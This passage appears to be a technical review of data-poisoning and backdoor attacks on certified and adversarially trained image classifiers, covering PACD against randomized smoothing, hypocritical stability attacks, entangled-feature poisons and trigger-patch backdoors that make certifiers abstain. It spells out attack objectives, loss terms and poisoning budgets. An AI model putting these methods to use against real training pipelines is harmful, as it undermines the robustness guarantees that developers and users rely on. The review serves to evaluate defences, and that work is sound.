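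On MNIST, the attack halved the average certified radius, but the models may still have been far from changing their answers. At σ = 0.5, an image with a certified radius of 1.48 gets at least 99.8% of the votes on noisy copies of the image for the correct class, and one with a radius of 0.73 gets at least 93%, so losing about seven votes in a hundred is enough to halve the radius. The CIFAR-10 result under Gaussian augmentation is more serious, because the models no longer classified most ships correctly.

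### Testing the poisoned models with an attack

A model may resist larger changes than its certificate covers, so a smaller certified radius does not by itself prove that the model is easier to fool. Poisoned data could in principle shrink the radius and leave the model about as robust as before.

Mehra and colleagues attacked the smoothed models directly with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the model's loss and pulls it back whenever it goes beyond a set distance from the original. They ran 100 steps at each ℓ2 limit in a range from 0.01 to 10, averaging over ten noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, and recorded the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction. For CIFAR-10 models trained with Gaussian augmentation at σ = 0.25, the mean size of that perturbation fell from 1.754 to 0.132.

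Apart from small sampling errors, the distance from an input to the nearest misclassified input is at least the certified radius and at most the size of the perturbation in a successful attack. The average distance was therefore between 0.521 and 1.754 for the clean models and between 0.059 and 0.132 for the poisoned models. Even if a better attack would have found much smaller perturbations that fooled the clean models, poisoning must have cut the average distance by about 75% or more.

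A perturbation of 1.754 corresponds to changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by about 8 of the usual 255 brightness levels, while one of 0.132 corresponds to changing about 1,100 values by a single level. The poison reduced the certified radius from a small but appreciable test-time perturbation to one close to the smallest an ordinary image file can record.

The certificates remained valid after the attack, and the low ACR accurately reflected the models' fragility. Models trained with MACER and SmoothAdv also kept more than half of their original ACR. Mehra and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the guarantees "become meaningless when the dataset is poisoned". But even a good training method can't be relied on to produce large radii when the data is poisoned.

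### Other classes, training methods and networks

Mehra and colleagues made a separate poison for each of the ten classes in both data sets and retrained five models with each poison. The ACR of the target class fell in all twenty cases, so the digit 8 and the ship class were not unusually weak targets. In these experiments, both the simulated training and the victim's used Gaussian augmentation.

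An attacker may guess the victim's training method wrongly, so Mehra and colleagues also tested poison optimized for one method on models trained with another. Poison optimized for Gaussian augmentation, for example, remained effective against MACER and SmoothAdv, according to TechTalks' *Adversarial machine learning*, an April 2021 article based partly on an interview with the study's lead author, Akshay Mehra.

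This differs markedly from the conventional poison. One likely reason is that all three robust methods train on images with Gaussian noise, so a pattern that affects the network through the noise in one method is likely to do so in the others. If that is right, the transfer results are weak evidence about certified models trained without noise, such as those trained with interval bounds.

The poison also worked on deeper networks. Mehra and colleagues computed it against ResNet-20 and then trained ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 from three random starts each. Poisoning reduced the ACR on ships for both, so an attacker can save a great deal of computation by using a small stand-in for the victim's network. But the three networks belong to one family and differ mainly in depth, and the attacker and the victim used the same noise level, σ = 0.5. A victim with a different kind of network or a different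 σ would be a harder test.

### Weight regularization as a defence

Weight regularization adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. This makes the network less likely to fit small peculiarities of the training images, and earlier research had found that it could reduce the effect of poisoning. Mehra and colleagues tried it on the digit 8, training with and without Gaussian noise and certifying at σ = 0.5. The table shows the ACR for clean and poisoned training data, averaged over three models.

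| Regularization strength | Without noise: clean | Without noise: poisoned | Fall | With noise: clean | With noise: poisoned | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 1.48 | 0.73 | 51% |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 97% | 1.49 | 0.62 | 58% |
| 0.01 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 57% | 1.29 | 0.58 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 17% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 15% |

On their conference poster, Mehra and colleagues list "Failure of weight regularization-based defense" among the key results. This is fair for models trained with noise. With the strongest regularization, poisoning reduces the ACR by 15%, but the fall is this small only because the clean model is so much worse. The poisoned model has an ACR of 0.72, against 0.73 without regularization. Mild regularization did no better. Most of the poisoned models have standard deviations of about 0.1, so the differences between their ACRs are hard to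 distinguish from chance.

The same defence, which failed when models were trained with noise, worked well when they were trained without it. Strong regularization raised the poisoned model's ACR from 0.01 to 0.68, while the clean model's fell only from 0.95 to 0.82. It also lowered the clean model's accuracy on the digit 8 from 99% to 92%. This success may be of little practical use to developers who want large certified radii, because they normally train with noise.

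The table also shows that poison can narrow the advantage of training with noise. On clean data without regularization, noise raised the ACR from 0.95 to 1.48. On poisoned data, the best model trained without noise scored 0.68 and the best with noise scored 0.73.

### Comparing changes to training images and test images

A limit of 0.03 per pixel value allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.66 in a CIFAR-10 image, if every value changes by the full amount. That is much larger than a certified radius of 0.5, more than three times the clean models' ACR on ships under Gaussian augmentation, and well above the sampling limit of 0.95 on certified radii at σ = 0.25. On MNIST, where an image has 784 values, a limit of 0.1 per value allows an ℓ2 change of up to 2.8, nearly twice the clean ACR of 1.48.

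The attacker can therefore change each training image by more than the certificates cover at test time. Fooling a clean model on a ship image took a mean perturbation of 1.754, only slightly more than the 1.66 allowed for each poisoned image. An attacker who could change test images as much as training images could often fool the clean model without poisoning anything.

Poisoning is more useful to an attacker who can make larger changes to images during data collection but only very small ones once the model is in use. For example, they might publish altered photographs online and later have to get past a system that compares incoming images with stored originals. They could fool the poisoned model with perturbations about thirteen times smaller than before, but only after altering about 4,500 training images.

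The linear example in the previous section helps explain why tiny pixel changes can do so much damage. With d coordinates instead of two, these changes move the boundary closer by at most ε√d/2. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.03, that limit is 0.83, which is larger than the clean ACR. A change too small to see in any one pixel can therefore move a boundary a long way when it is repeated consistently over thousands of pixels. Under Gaussian augmentation, the measured ACR fell by 0.462, which is within this limit, although the limit need not apply to a neural network because its boundary is not flat.

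### Poisoning 1% of the training data

Few attackers could alter every picture of a ship in someone else's data set. Mehra and colleagues also tested a smaller attack that altered 500 images, or 1% of CIFAR-10. They chose five test images of birds at random and, for each one, poisoned the 500 bird images closest to it and trained three models with Gaussian augmentation. The mean certified radius of the five test images fell by 59%, from 0.63 to 0.26.

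The attacker had a much easier goal in this experiment than in the main one, because they needed to affect only one known image instead of a whole class. They could also choose the training images most likely to influence it. The pixel limit was twice as large, at 0.06, or about 15 brightness levels. That allows an ℓ2 change of up to 3.3 per image, about five times the targets' original radius. 1% of the data set is still about a tenth of all the birds. With only five targets, the average could easily be quite different for another sample.

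The measured reduction in certified radii was 0.37, more than the linear theory allows. Under that theory, altering about a tenth of a class by 0.06 is equivalent to altering the whole class by about 0.006, which could reduce the radii by at most about 0.18. A network can learn something specific to the region around the target, and concentrating the poison there apparently increased the damage.

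An attack on one image would also be much harder to notice. If the damage stayed close to the target, cutting one radius by 0.37 would lower the average over 500 test birds by less than 0.001. A developer who certified the model before release would miss the attack unless the target were in the test set and they examined it individually.

No one has tested the case between these two experiments, in which an attacker alters a small part of a class and tries to reduce the radii of the whole class. This is arguably the most relevant case for a data set collected from many contributors. Under the linear rule, the damage would shrink in proportion to the share of poisoned images, but the rule was wrong by at least a factor of two in the bird experiment.

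### Knowledge and computing power

In the interview with TechTalks, Mehra called PACD a "grey box" attack, because the attacker knows the victim's network design and training method but not its weights. The transfer experiments suggest that rough knowledge of the design and method is enough, at least among similar networks and noise-based methods. The attacker also needs a copy of the rest of the training set, which may be a bigger obstacle, since few outsiders would know the exact contents of a private collection.

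Computing power limited the scale of the experiments. Mehra and colleagues used one workstation with two graphics cards, and did not attempt ImageNet because solving the nested optimization over so many batches required too much computation. Mehra told TechTalks that poison made for moderately deep networks transferred well to much deeper ones, which would reduce the computation needed. He also suggested computing the poison on part of a large training set and testing whether it works on the full set, but left this as an open question.

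The attack could be easier or harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. ImageNet's images are larger, so the same limit per pixel value allows a larger ℓ2 change. It also has a thousand classes, so poisoning an entire class would take only about 0.1% of the data, compared with 10% in the CIFAR-10 experiments. On the other hand, each batch in the simulated training would contain few or no images of the target class unless the attacker deliberately included them.

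### Later research

A limited search of work published up to 2026 found no independent replication of PACD, no detailed criticism of it, and no attempt to repeat it on a larger scale. All measurements of its effects given here come from the team that designed it.

*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) and *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025), both on randomized smoothing, cite the attack. As its title indicates, the first tries to improve a smoothed model's certificates for the class where they are worst, a problem that also arises without poisoning.

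Research on guarantees for training data has mostly addressed a different problem from the one PACD raises. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024), for instance, proves that small changes to training images cannot alter a prediction, but it assumes an unperturbed test input, so its guarantee alone would not limit how far poison can shrink a certified radius.

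## Poisoned data against adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most common defence against test-time perturbations, although it offers no certificate. The developer perturbs each training image to maximise the loss, within a training budget that is typically 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel value on CIFAR-10. Developers judge the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Poison can lower robust accuracy much as it can shrink certified radii. Around 2021, however, several researchers recommended adversarial training as a remedy for poison.

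### The case for adversarial training

The main argument comes from Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*. They considered clean-label poison that aims to lower ordinary accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered test images. If the attacker moved a training image by at most ε, the original image still lies within ε of the poisoned copy. Adversarial training with budget ε minimizes the highest loss anywhere within ε of that copy, and the loss at the original cannot exceed this maximum. Averaging over all the data gives

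loss on clean data ≤ worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data.

The developer can bound the model's loss on the clean images without seeing them. If the training budget is smaller than the attacker's, the clean images may lie outside the region that adversarial training searches, so the bound is no longer guaranteed. A larger budget preserves the bound but makes it looser.

An attacker could exploit two weaknesses in the theorem's upper bound on loss. The bound is useful only if training can make the worst-case loss low, and poisoned data might prevent that. It also applies only to clean test inputs, so it doesn't limit the loss on perturbed ones.

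The defence worked very well in experiments. Tao and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 in six ways, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels. With ordinary training, the poisons cut accuracy from 95% to between 9% and 61%. Adversarial training gave an accuracy of 83% to 87% with poisoned training data and 85% with clean training data. One of the poisons added the same random pattern to every image of a class. It took about six seconds to make and reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network to chance level.

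Random noise of the same maximum size worked much less well than the adversarial search, leaving accuracy between 11% and 63%. Mehra and colleagues had found that noise neutralized a conventional poison, but they used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation about fourteen times larger.

The usual explanation involves non-robust features, which are patterns in an image that help predict its label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) gives the example of a dog picture that an attacker has altered to contain faint "cat" features. An ordinary network learns to associate those features with the label "dog" and then misclassifies real cats. Adversarial training discourages this by repeatedly finding perturbations that erase the faint features, so the network has to rely on features that survive them.

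*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapted adversarial training to several other kinds of poison and described it as a general strategy that could extend to "novel future attacks". Tao and colleagues, however, noticed that different poisons affected robust accuracy differently, and recommended studying this further.

### Stability attacks and hypocritical perturbations

All five members of the team, joined by Hongxin Wei, followed this up in a second study. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, defined a stability attack as poisoning that aims to lower the robust accuracy of the trained model. Formally, the attacker changes each training image by at most ε in order to

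maximize the average of max L(f_P(x + δ), y) over clean test examples (x, y),

where f_P is the model that results from training on the poisoned set P, L is its loss, and the inner maximum runs over all test-time perturbations δ of size at most ε. This is the same nested structure as in PACD, with robust loss in place of the certified radius.

Tao and colleagues avoid solving the nested problem directly by training a "crafting" model on clean data, then perturbing each training image to lower this model's loss on the correct label. A picture of a ship, for example, becomes even easier to classify as a ship. They call these perturbations hypocritical because the changes seem to help the learner. But the perturbations mostly strengthen non-robust features, which the victim's model comes to rely on and an attacker can reverse at test time.

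The poison worked best when the crafting model had been through weak adversarial training, with a budget of 2 levels instead of 8. An ordinary model probably relies on features so fragile that the victim's training discards them even after the attacker has strengthened them, while a very robust model relies on features that nobody can reverse later. Poisoning all of CIFAR-10 took about 36 minutes, including training the crafting model.

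### A model in which the usual budget fails

Tao and colleagues proved that the attack works in a simple statistical setting. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and several numerical features. One strong feature has mean y, and each of d weak features has mean ηy, where η is much smaller than 1. Every feature has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but many of them together can be more informative than the strong one.

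The best ordinary classifier multiplies each feature by a weight equal to its average (1 for the strong feature, η for the weak ones), adds up the results and takes the sign. Suppose η = 0.05, d = 1,200 and σ = 1/3. This classifier is right on practically every clean input. But an attacker who can shift each feature by ε = 0.1 can turn the weak averages from 0.05 to −0.05 for a positive example. All 1,200 weak features then count against the correct label, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 99.9% on clean inputs and 99.7% under the same attack.

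Adversarial training on clean data produces the second classifier. With a training budget b, the worst perturbation reduces the usefulness of every feature by b, so the best robust weights are found by subtracting b from the size of each feature's average and setting the weight to zero if nothing is left. With b = 0.1, the strong feature, whose average is 1, gets a weight of 0.9, while the weak features, whose averages are 0.05, get zero.

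The hypocritical poison shifts every feature by 0.1 towards its label, which raises the averages to 1.1 and 0.15. Adversarial training then subtracts 0.1, so the poison cancels the defence and training produces weights of 1.0 and 0.05, the same as those of the fragile ordinary classifier.

| Poison | Training budget | Weight, strong feature | Weight, each weak feature | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy under attack |
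|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 away from the label | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 towards the label | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.05 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 towards the label | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Conventional poison shifts the features away from the label, which is harmless here because the weak averages end up at −0.05, still smaller in magnitude than the amount subtracted. The damaging poison makes the classes look more distinct than they are, as in the linear analysis of PACD.

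The remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is a training budget of ε + η, which removes the weak features again. Tao and colleagues proved that any smaller budget leaves some weight on all of them. For data in general, they proved that a budget of 2ε is enough. The poison and the test-time attacker each move the original image by at most ε, so the perturbed test image lies within 2ε of the poisoned training image. As with the 2021 theorem, this gives an upper bound on the loss, which is useful only if training with the larger budget succeeds.

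### Results on image data

Tao and colleagues then poisoned every training image in four data sets and trained a ResNet-18 network on them. The poison and the adversarial training could each change a pixel by at most 8 brightness levels. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks and is much harder to withstand than any one of them.

| Data set | Ordinary accuracy, clean training data | Ordinary accuracy, poisoned | Robust accuracy, clean training data | Robust accuracy, poisoned |
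|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.2% | 88.1% | 47.0% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 24.3% | 18.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.0% | 96.1% | 50.5% | 35.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 49.3% | 55.9% | 18.5% | 12.5% |

The models lost between 23% and 32% of their robust accuracy, a serious loss but far smaller than the collapse in the statistical model. Four earlier poisons, designed to lower ordinary accuracy, left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 44.8% and 47.3%, so the hypocritical poison clearly worked in a new way. It also transferred to five other network designs, lowering their robust accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points under a somewhat weaker attack.

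The rise in ordinary accuracy is the most awkward result for a defender, because a developer who saw 88% instead of the expected 82% would probably be pleased. Adversarial training normally lowers ordinary accuracy by suppressing non-robust features, and the poison recovers part of the loss by restoring those features. The 2021 experiments showed a faint sign of this. Adversarial training on one of the six poisons, an early hypocritical one, gave 86.7% ordinary accuracy, compared with 85.2% from training on clean data.

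The attacker needs to control most of the training set. Tao and colleagues measured robust accuracy against 20-step projected gradient descent. It was 50.6% both with clean data and with 20% of the images poisoned, then fell to 49.2% with 40% poisoned, 47.0% with 60%, and 41.5% with 90%. An outsider who contributes a few images to a scraped data set would achieve nothing. Tao and colleagues describe an organisation that agrees to release its own data but does not want competitors to build robust models from it. This attacker controls every image and needs no knowledge of the victim's network.

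### The price of a larger budget

On the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, increasing the training budget from 8 levels to 14 raised robust accuracy from 35.4% to 48.6%, slightly above the figure for clean data with the usual budget. Ordinary accuracy fell 8 points to 80.0%, but this is only 2 points below the model trained on clean data, so the loss is modest if the developer knows that the data is poisoned. Two variants of adversarial training, TRADES and MART, recovered to nearly 48% robust accuracy with budgets of 12 and 14 levels.

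These budgets are 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's, which a developer will not usually know. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that searching for a good budget takes a lot of computation and that very large budgets can keep a network from learning well. Earlier attacks had beaten adversarial training by exceeding its budget. In one they describe, the attacker changed pixel values by up to 32 levels while the victim trained against changes of up to 8 or 16.

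The search also requires clean images. In the statistical example, suppose the developer measures accuracy on held-out poisoned data under attacks of size 0.1. The fragile classifier scores almost 100%, because the held-out data also contains the strengthened weak features, while the robust classifier scores 99.9%. A developer who picked the training budget by this test would slightly prefer the budget that produces the fragile classifier.

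Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, offer some theory for what happens on poisoned held-out data. They study the robust generalization gap, the difference between a model's worst-case loss on new data from the same source and its worst-case loss on the training set. ("Stability" in their title refers to how little the trained model changes if the developer replaces one training example, not to stability attacks.) Unlike earlier bounds on this gap, theirs depends on the data distribution, through quantities such as the variance of the training gradients and the curvature of the loss at the starting weights. Poisoning alters these quantities and therefore the bound.

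To test this, Wang and colleagues poisoned both the training set and the test set. On CIFAR-10, the effective stability attacks narrowed the gap. On CIFAR-100, stronger hypocritical poison lowered robust test accuracy and also narrowed the gap on the poisoned distribution. A large gap is the standard warning sign of overfitting in adversarial training, so this check would show less sign of overfitting as the poison did more damage. The theory explains the direction of the effect better than its size. For the kind of loss neural networks have, the bound levels off at a positive value as the training set grows, instead of falling towards zero.

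### Detecting the loss of robustness

Anyone who certifies clean images class by class can see that PACD reduces certified radii. But adversarial training produces no certified radii, so a developer can detect the damage from poisoning only by attacking the model, and a weak attack can miss it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single-step attack that takes little compute. Under FGSM, the poisoned CIFAR-10 model of Tao and colleagues had an accuracy of 47.9%, compared with 56.6% for a model trained on clean data. Only a developer who has a model trained on clean data can make that comparison. The clean model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.0%, so a developer who ran only FGSM on the poisoned model and compared the result with published AutoAttack figures would see no problem.

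Weak attacks can also make a remedy look more effective than it is. Adding AutoAugment, a set of automatic image alterations, to adversarial training appeared to raise the poisoned model's robust accuracy from 37.6% to 40.2% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Under the stronger AutoAttack, robust accuracy did not improve (35.4% without AutoAugment and 35.1% with it).

A sound certifier with loose bounds errs in the opposite direction and reports too little robustness.

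Even so, certification would not catch every case of hypocritical poisoning. In the statistical example, as in the linear analysis of PACD, the certified ℓ2 radius is the distance to the decision boundary. The average radius would double, from 1.0 for the classifier that uses only the strong feature to 2.0 for the poisoned one, while accuracy under shifts of 0.1 per feature fell from 99.7% to 0.1%. This is possible because shifting all 1,201 features by 0.1 has an ℓ2 size of about 3.5, well beyond either average radius. A certifier for ℓ∞ perturbations, such as interval bounds, would reveal the loss. This calculation covers only one toy model, and a smoothed neural network might behave differently, but developers should certify against the kind of perturbation they expect.

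### Entangled features and later attacks

The stability attack does not refute the original 2021 claim, since adversarial training did preserve ordinary accuracy. In *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2023) challenged that claim with EntF, a poison that lowers ordinary accuracy even when the training budget is as large as the attacker's. On CIFAR-10, with both budgets at 8 levels, they report an accuracy drop of 13.31%, seven times the effect of existing methods and equivalent to discarding 83% of the training data.

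EntF, short for "entangled features", makes images from different classes share features. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. Within a network's internal representation of the images, one version pushes each training image away from the centre of its own class, and the other pulls it towards the centre of the nearest other class.

This is compatible with the 2021 theorem, which guarantees that the loss on clean data is no higher than the worst-case loss around the poisoned data. When the classes overlap, no amount of training makes that worst-case loss low, so the guarantee still holds but is too weak to help. Hypocritical poison instead keeps the worst-case loss around the poisoned data low, so that training appears to go well. EntF would therefore show up in an ordinary accuracy test on clean images, whereas hypocritical poison improves the result of that test.

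Much of the later work concerns "unlearnable examples", which are images that their owners poison before publication so that others can't usefully train on them without permission. The purpose is protective, but the technical contest is the same. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) outlines its history. Adversarial training defeated the first generation of these poisons. In 2022, a method called robust error-minimizing noise overcame adversarial training by simulating it while computing the poison. Defenders against the poison then began cleaning the images before training, either by compressing them or by using a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), and these methods worked against the existing poisons.

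Attackers have since claimed further gains:

- *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports that adversarial training on its poisoned data reached only 74.5% accuracy, 21.5% below training on the original data. The comparison seems to be with ordinary training, so part of the difference is probably the usual cost of adversarial training, which was about 9 points in the 2021 experiments.
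- Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, designed a poison that makes a network's representations of images in the same class more alike. It cut the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network on CIFAR-10 from 94% to 10%, and they report that it also beats earlier poisons under adversarial training.
- The 2026 attack by Wang and colleagues, called DUNE, combines small pixel changes with a shift in the brightness of each colour channel that is the same for every image in a class. They report that it outperformed 12 earlier schemes across seven defences.

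The colour shift in DUNE is a sensible response to the theory. The 2021 theorem and the 2ε rule both assume that the attacker stays within a stated distance of the original image, measured in the same way as the training budget. DUNE instead limits its colour shift by how similar the images look, so a budget in brightness levels per pixel may not cover it. A developer could widen the search in adversarial training to include colour shifts. Wang and colleagues tested two defences designed with knowledge of their attack, and the attack still worked, but defences from other teams would be a better test.

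Researchers who design poisoning attacks currently claim to be ahead of the defences on ordinary accuracy, though mostly based on their own experiments against defences that existed when they wrote. Robust accuracy has received less attention. The Bayes-error, mutual-information and DUNE attacks all aim to reduce ordinary accuracy, and restoring it by cleaning the data has not by itself restored robustness. A developer who cleans a suspect data set and then trains adversarially would still have to test the model with a strong attack on trusted images to find out how robust it is.

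## Poisoned data that makes a certifier abstain

Testing on trusted images can expose both PACD and hypocritical poison, because both weaken the model on ordinary inputs. A backdoor that has no effect on those inputs will pass the same test. Lorenz and colleagues built such backdoors against bound-based certifiers, which propagate intervals or linear bounds through the network. They aimed to make the certifier fail whenever an image contains a small trigger, so that the system abstains.

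The trigger in their experiments is a 4×4-pixel white square in the upper left corner. They measured test-time perturbations by ℓ∞ size, where ε = 0.02 is about 5 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

### Random labels and narrow margins

In a conventional backdoor attack, every training image with the trigger has the same false label, such as "3". The network learns to predict "3" with high confidence whenever the trigger is present. A certifier may well prove that prediction robust, which doesn't help an attacker who wants the system to abstain.

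In the data-only attack by Lorenz and colleagues, the attacker instead gives each triggered image a random label and adds these images to the training set without changing the existing data. Adding 1% to MNIST's 60,000 training images takes 600 triggered images, about 60 for each digit's label, regardless of what they show. The attacker needs only some sample images and a patch, whereas PACD required a simulated training run and a gradient for every poisoned pixel.

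Since the labels of triggered images are random, the network does best in training by giving all ten digits about the same score on those images. To issue a certificate, a certifier needs a large enough gap between the top score and the runner-up. Suppose a picture of a seven gets a score of 6.0 for "7" and 1.0 for the runner-up, and the certifier can show that no permitted perturbation moves either score by more than 1.5. The score for "7" can't fall below 4.5 and the runner-up can't rise above 2.5, so the certifier issues a certificate. With the trigger added, the scores might be 1.2 and 1.0. If the bounds are just as wide, "7" could fall to −0.3 while the runner-up rises to 2.5, so the certifier abstains, even though "7" is still the network's answer.

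### Certification rates on MNIST

Lorenz and colleagues trained a small network of four fully connected layers in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, and what they call provable training. Provable training puts the certifier's bounds into the loss using CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with CROWN's linear ones.

The table gives certification rates at ε = 0.02, with 1% poison. A certification rate is the percentage of predictions, right or wrong, that have a certificate, so it can be higher than the model's accuracy.

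| Training method | Ordinary images, clean training data | Ordinary images, poisoned | Triggered images, clean training data | Triggered images, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.5% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Adversarial | 92.1% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 15.7% |
| Provable | 97.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

With adversarial training, the poison lowered the certification rate by 0.6 percentage points on ordinary images and by 76.6 points on triggered images. Models trained on clean data certified triggered images as often as ordinary ones, so the patch alone does not cause the drop.

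A developer who tested the poisoned model before release would find little evidence of the attack. Accuracy on ordinary images was the same as without the attack. The certification rate on those images fell further at some larger values of ε, but by no more than 6 points.

Someone who looked through the training data would have a better chance of spotting the poison. About nine in ten of the added images are mislabeled, and all of them have a white square in the same corner, so the attack is much cruder than a clean-label one. The attacker relies on adding so few images that they are easy to miss.

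Even fewer poisoned images may be enough. In a separate experiment with ordinary training at ε = 0.02, poisoning 0.5% of the training data cut the certification rate on triggered images to 8.9%, and poisoning 1% cut it to 3.5%. The 3.5% should match the 15.6% in the table, because the settings appear to be the same. Lorenz and colleagues don't explain the difference or report how much results varied between training runs, so gaps of about ten points between these figures probably mean little.

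### An attacker who controls the training loss

A supplier who trains the model for the victim can aim at the certifier directly. In this version of the attack, the supplier minimizes

α·L_nat + β·L_rob + γ·L_bckd,

where L_nat is the usual classification loss, L_rob is the CROWN-IBP loss, and α, β and γ are weights. The first two terms keep accuracy and certification high on ordinary images. The third applies to triggered images. If y is the correct class, it is

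L_bckd = max(0, the smallest value of (lower bound of y's score − upper bound of i's score) over all other classes i).

In the example of the seven, the lower bound of 4.5 and the upper bound of 2.5 give a backdoor loss of 2.0. Training reduces this loss until the two ranges meet and the certifier can no longer prove "7". The loss has a minimum of zero because training could otherwise lower it without limit and diverge. Lorenz and colleagues computed the backdoor loss at half the usual ε, which they found helped the backdoor work on new images.

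When the attacker controlled the loss, the certification rate at ε = 0.02 was 97.1% on ordinary images and 14.6% on triggered ones. With random labels, the rate on triggered images was 33.8% when the victim used provable training, so controlling the loss gives the attacker a clear advantage in that case. Against the other two training methods, random labels worked about as well as controlling the loss.

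The backdoor loss is also zero if the network confidently gives a triggered image the wrong class, and the certifier may then certify that wrong class. This probably explains why a fifth of triggered images kept a certificate at ε = 0.05. Lorenz and colleagues also tried a fourth term that rewards correct answers on triggered images, so the network has to classify them correctly while the certifier remains unable to prove the answer. At ε = 0.05, the certification rate on triggered images fell to 0.0%, with 98.6% accuracy. At ε = 0.01 this version hardly worked, and 95.7% of triggered images kept a certificate, because a network that classifies an image correctly will usually still do so after very small changes to the image.

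That fall from 94.8% for a clean model to zero, caused by an attacker who controls the loss, is the source of the abstract's claim that 1% poisoned data can reduce certified robustness "by up to 95 percentage points". In the main MNIST results, the largest fall from poisoned data alone is 77 points, under adversarial training. The published version, *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2023), claims instead that 1% poison can make the model unavailable for up to 100% of inputs when the attacker inserts the trigger. An abstention rate of 100% can overstate the poison's effect. In the earlier version's results for ordinary training at ε = 0.04, the certifier abstained on every triggered image after poisoning, but it already abstained on 79% of them when the training data was clean.

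### Certificates for wrong answers

Random labels affected provable training differently from the other methods. The next table shows the percentage of triggered images with a certificate after 1% poisoning. Lorenz and colleagues trained separate models for each ε.

| Training method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
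| Adversarial | 49.9% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Provable | 49.2% | 33.8% | 45.9% | 84.7% | 93.6% |

Provably trained models averaged 8.8% accuracy on triggered images over the five values of ε, slightly worse than guessing among ten digits. Yet at ε = 0.05, provable training kept the certification rate on these images within about a point of its value without the attack, so that rate alone would make the defence look successful.

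The paper does not give the accuracy at ε = 0.05 separately, but it was at most 44%, because the average over all five values of ε is 8.8% and the other four accuracies can't be below zero. Since 93.6% of the images received certificates at ε = 0.05, more than half of those certificates must be for wrong answers. If the accuracy was close to the average, about nine in ten are.

Lorenz and colleagues conjecture that provable training emphasizes robustness so heavily that a network without meaningful labels to learn from settles on arbitrary but robust predictions. The very tight bounds that provable training produces may also matter. In the earlier example, scores of 1.2 and 1.0 failed certification because either could move by 1.5. If neither could move by more than 0.05, the same lead would be certified, even if it were an accident of training.

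The paper treats provable training as an exception where the attack fails, because it does not produce the abstentions the attacker wanted. This may well be worse for people who rely on the system, because nobody rechecks a certified answer, whereas a person handling an abstention might recognise the digit or notice the white square.

An attacker can also seek such certificates without poisoning the training data. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defenses with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq et al.) studies attacks on probabilistic certifiers that try to both mislead the classifier and obtain a certificate for the altered input. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers present certified defences, argues that current guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security" for users who don't know the technical details. That seems too harsh on the proofs themselves,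 but it does apply to users who think a certificate means the answer is correct.

### Why the trigger lies outside the certified radius

A certificate guarantees a model's prediction only within a certain radius of the image, whether or not the model is poisoned. A model can therefore have a certificate on an ordinary image and still change its prediction when someone adds a trigger such as a patch, but only if the trigger moves the image outside that radius.

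The white patch is far larger than any change the certificates cover. The corner of an MNIST image is normally black, so the patch raises 16 pixel values from 0 to 1. Its ℓ∞ size is 1.0, twenty times the largest ε in the experiments. An attacker limited to 0.05 could lighten the corner by only about 13 brightness levels. If an image has a certificate at 0.05, lightening it that much can't alter the prediction, however the training data was poisoned.

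Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) face a similar conflict in their theory of backdoors, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. They assume that a trigger changes an input only slightly and that small changes do not alter the model's predictions, which seem incompatible. They resolve this by requiring only that most small changes leave the prediction unchanged. In a high-dimensional space, a model can withstand nearly every random perturbation and still have a few directions in which a small step changes its prediction. A certificate, by contrast, rules out any such direction within its radius.

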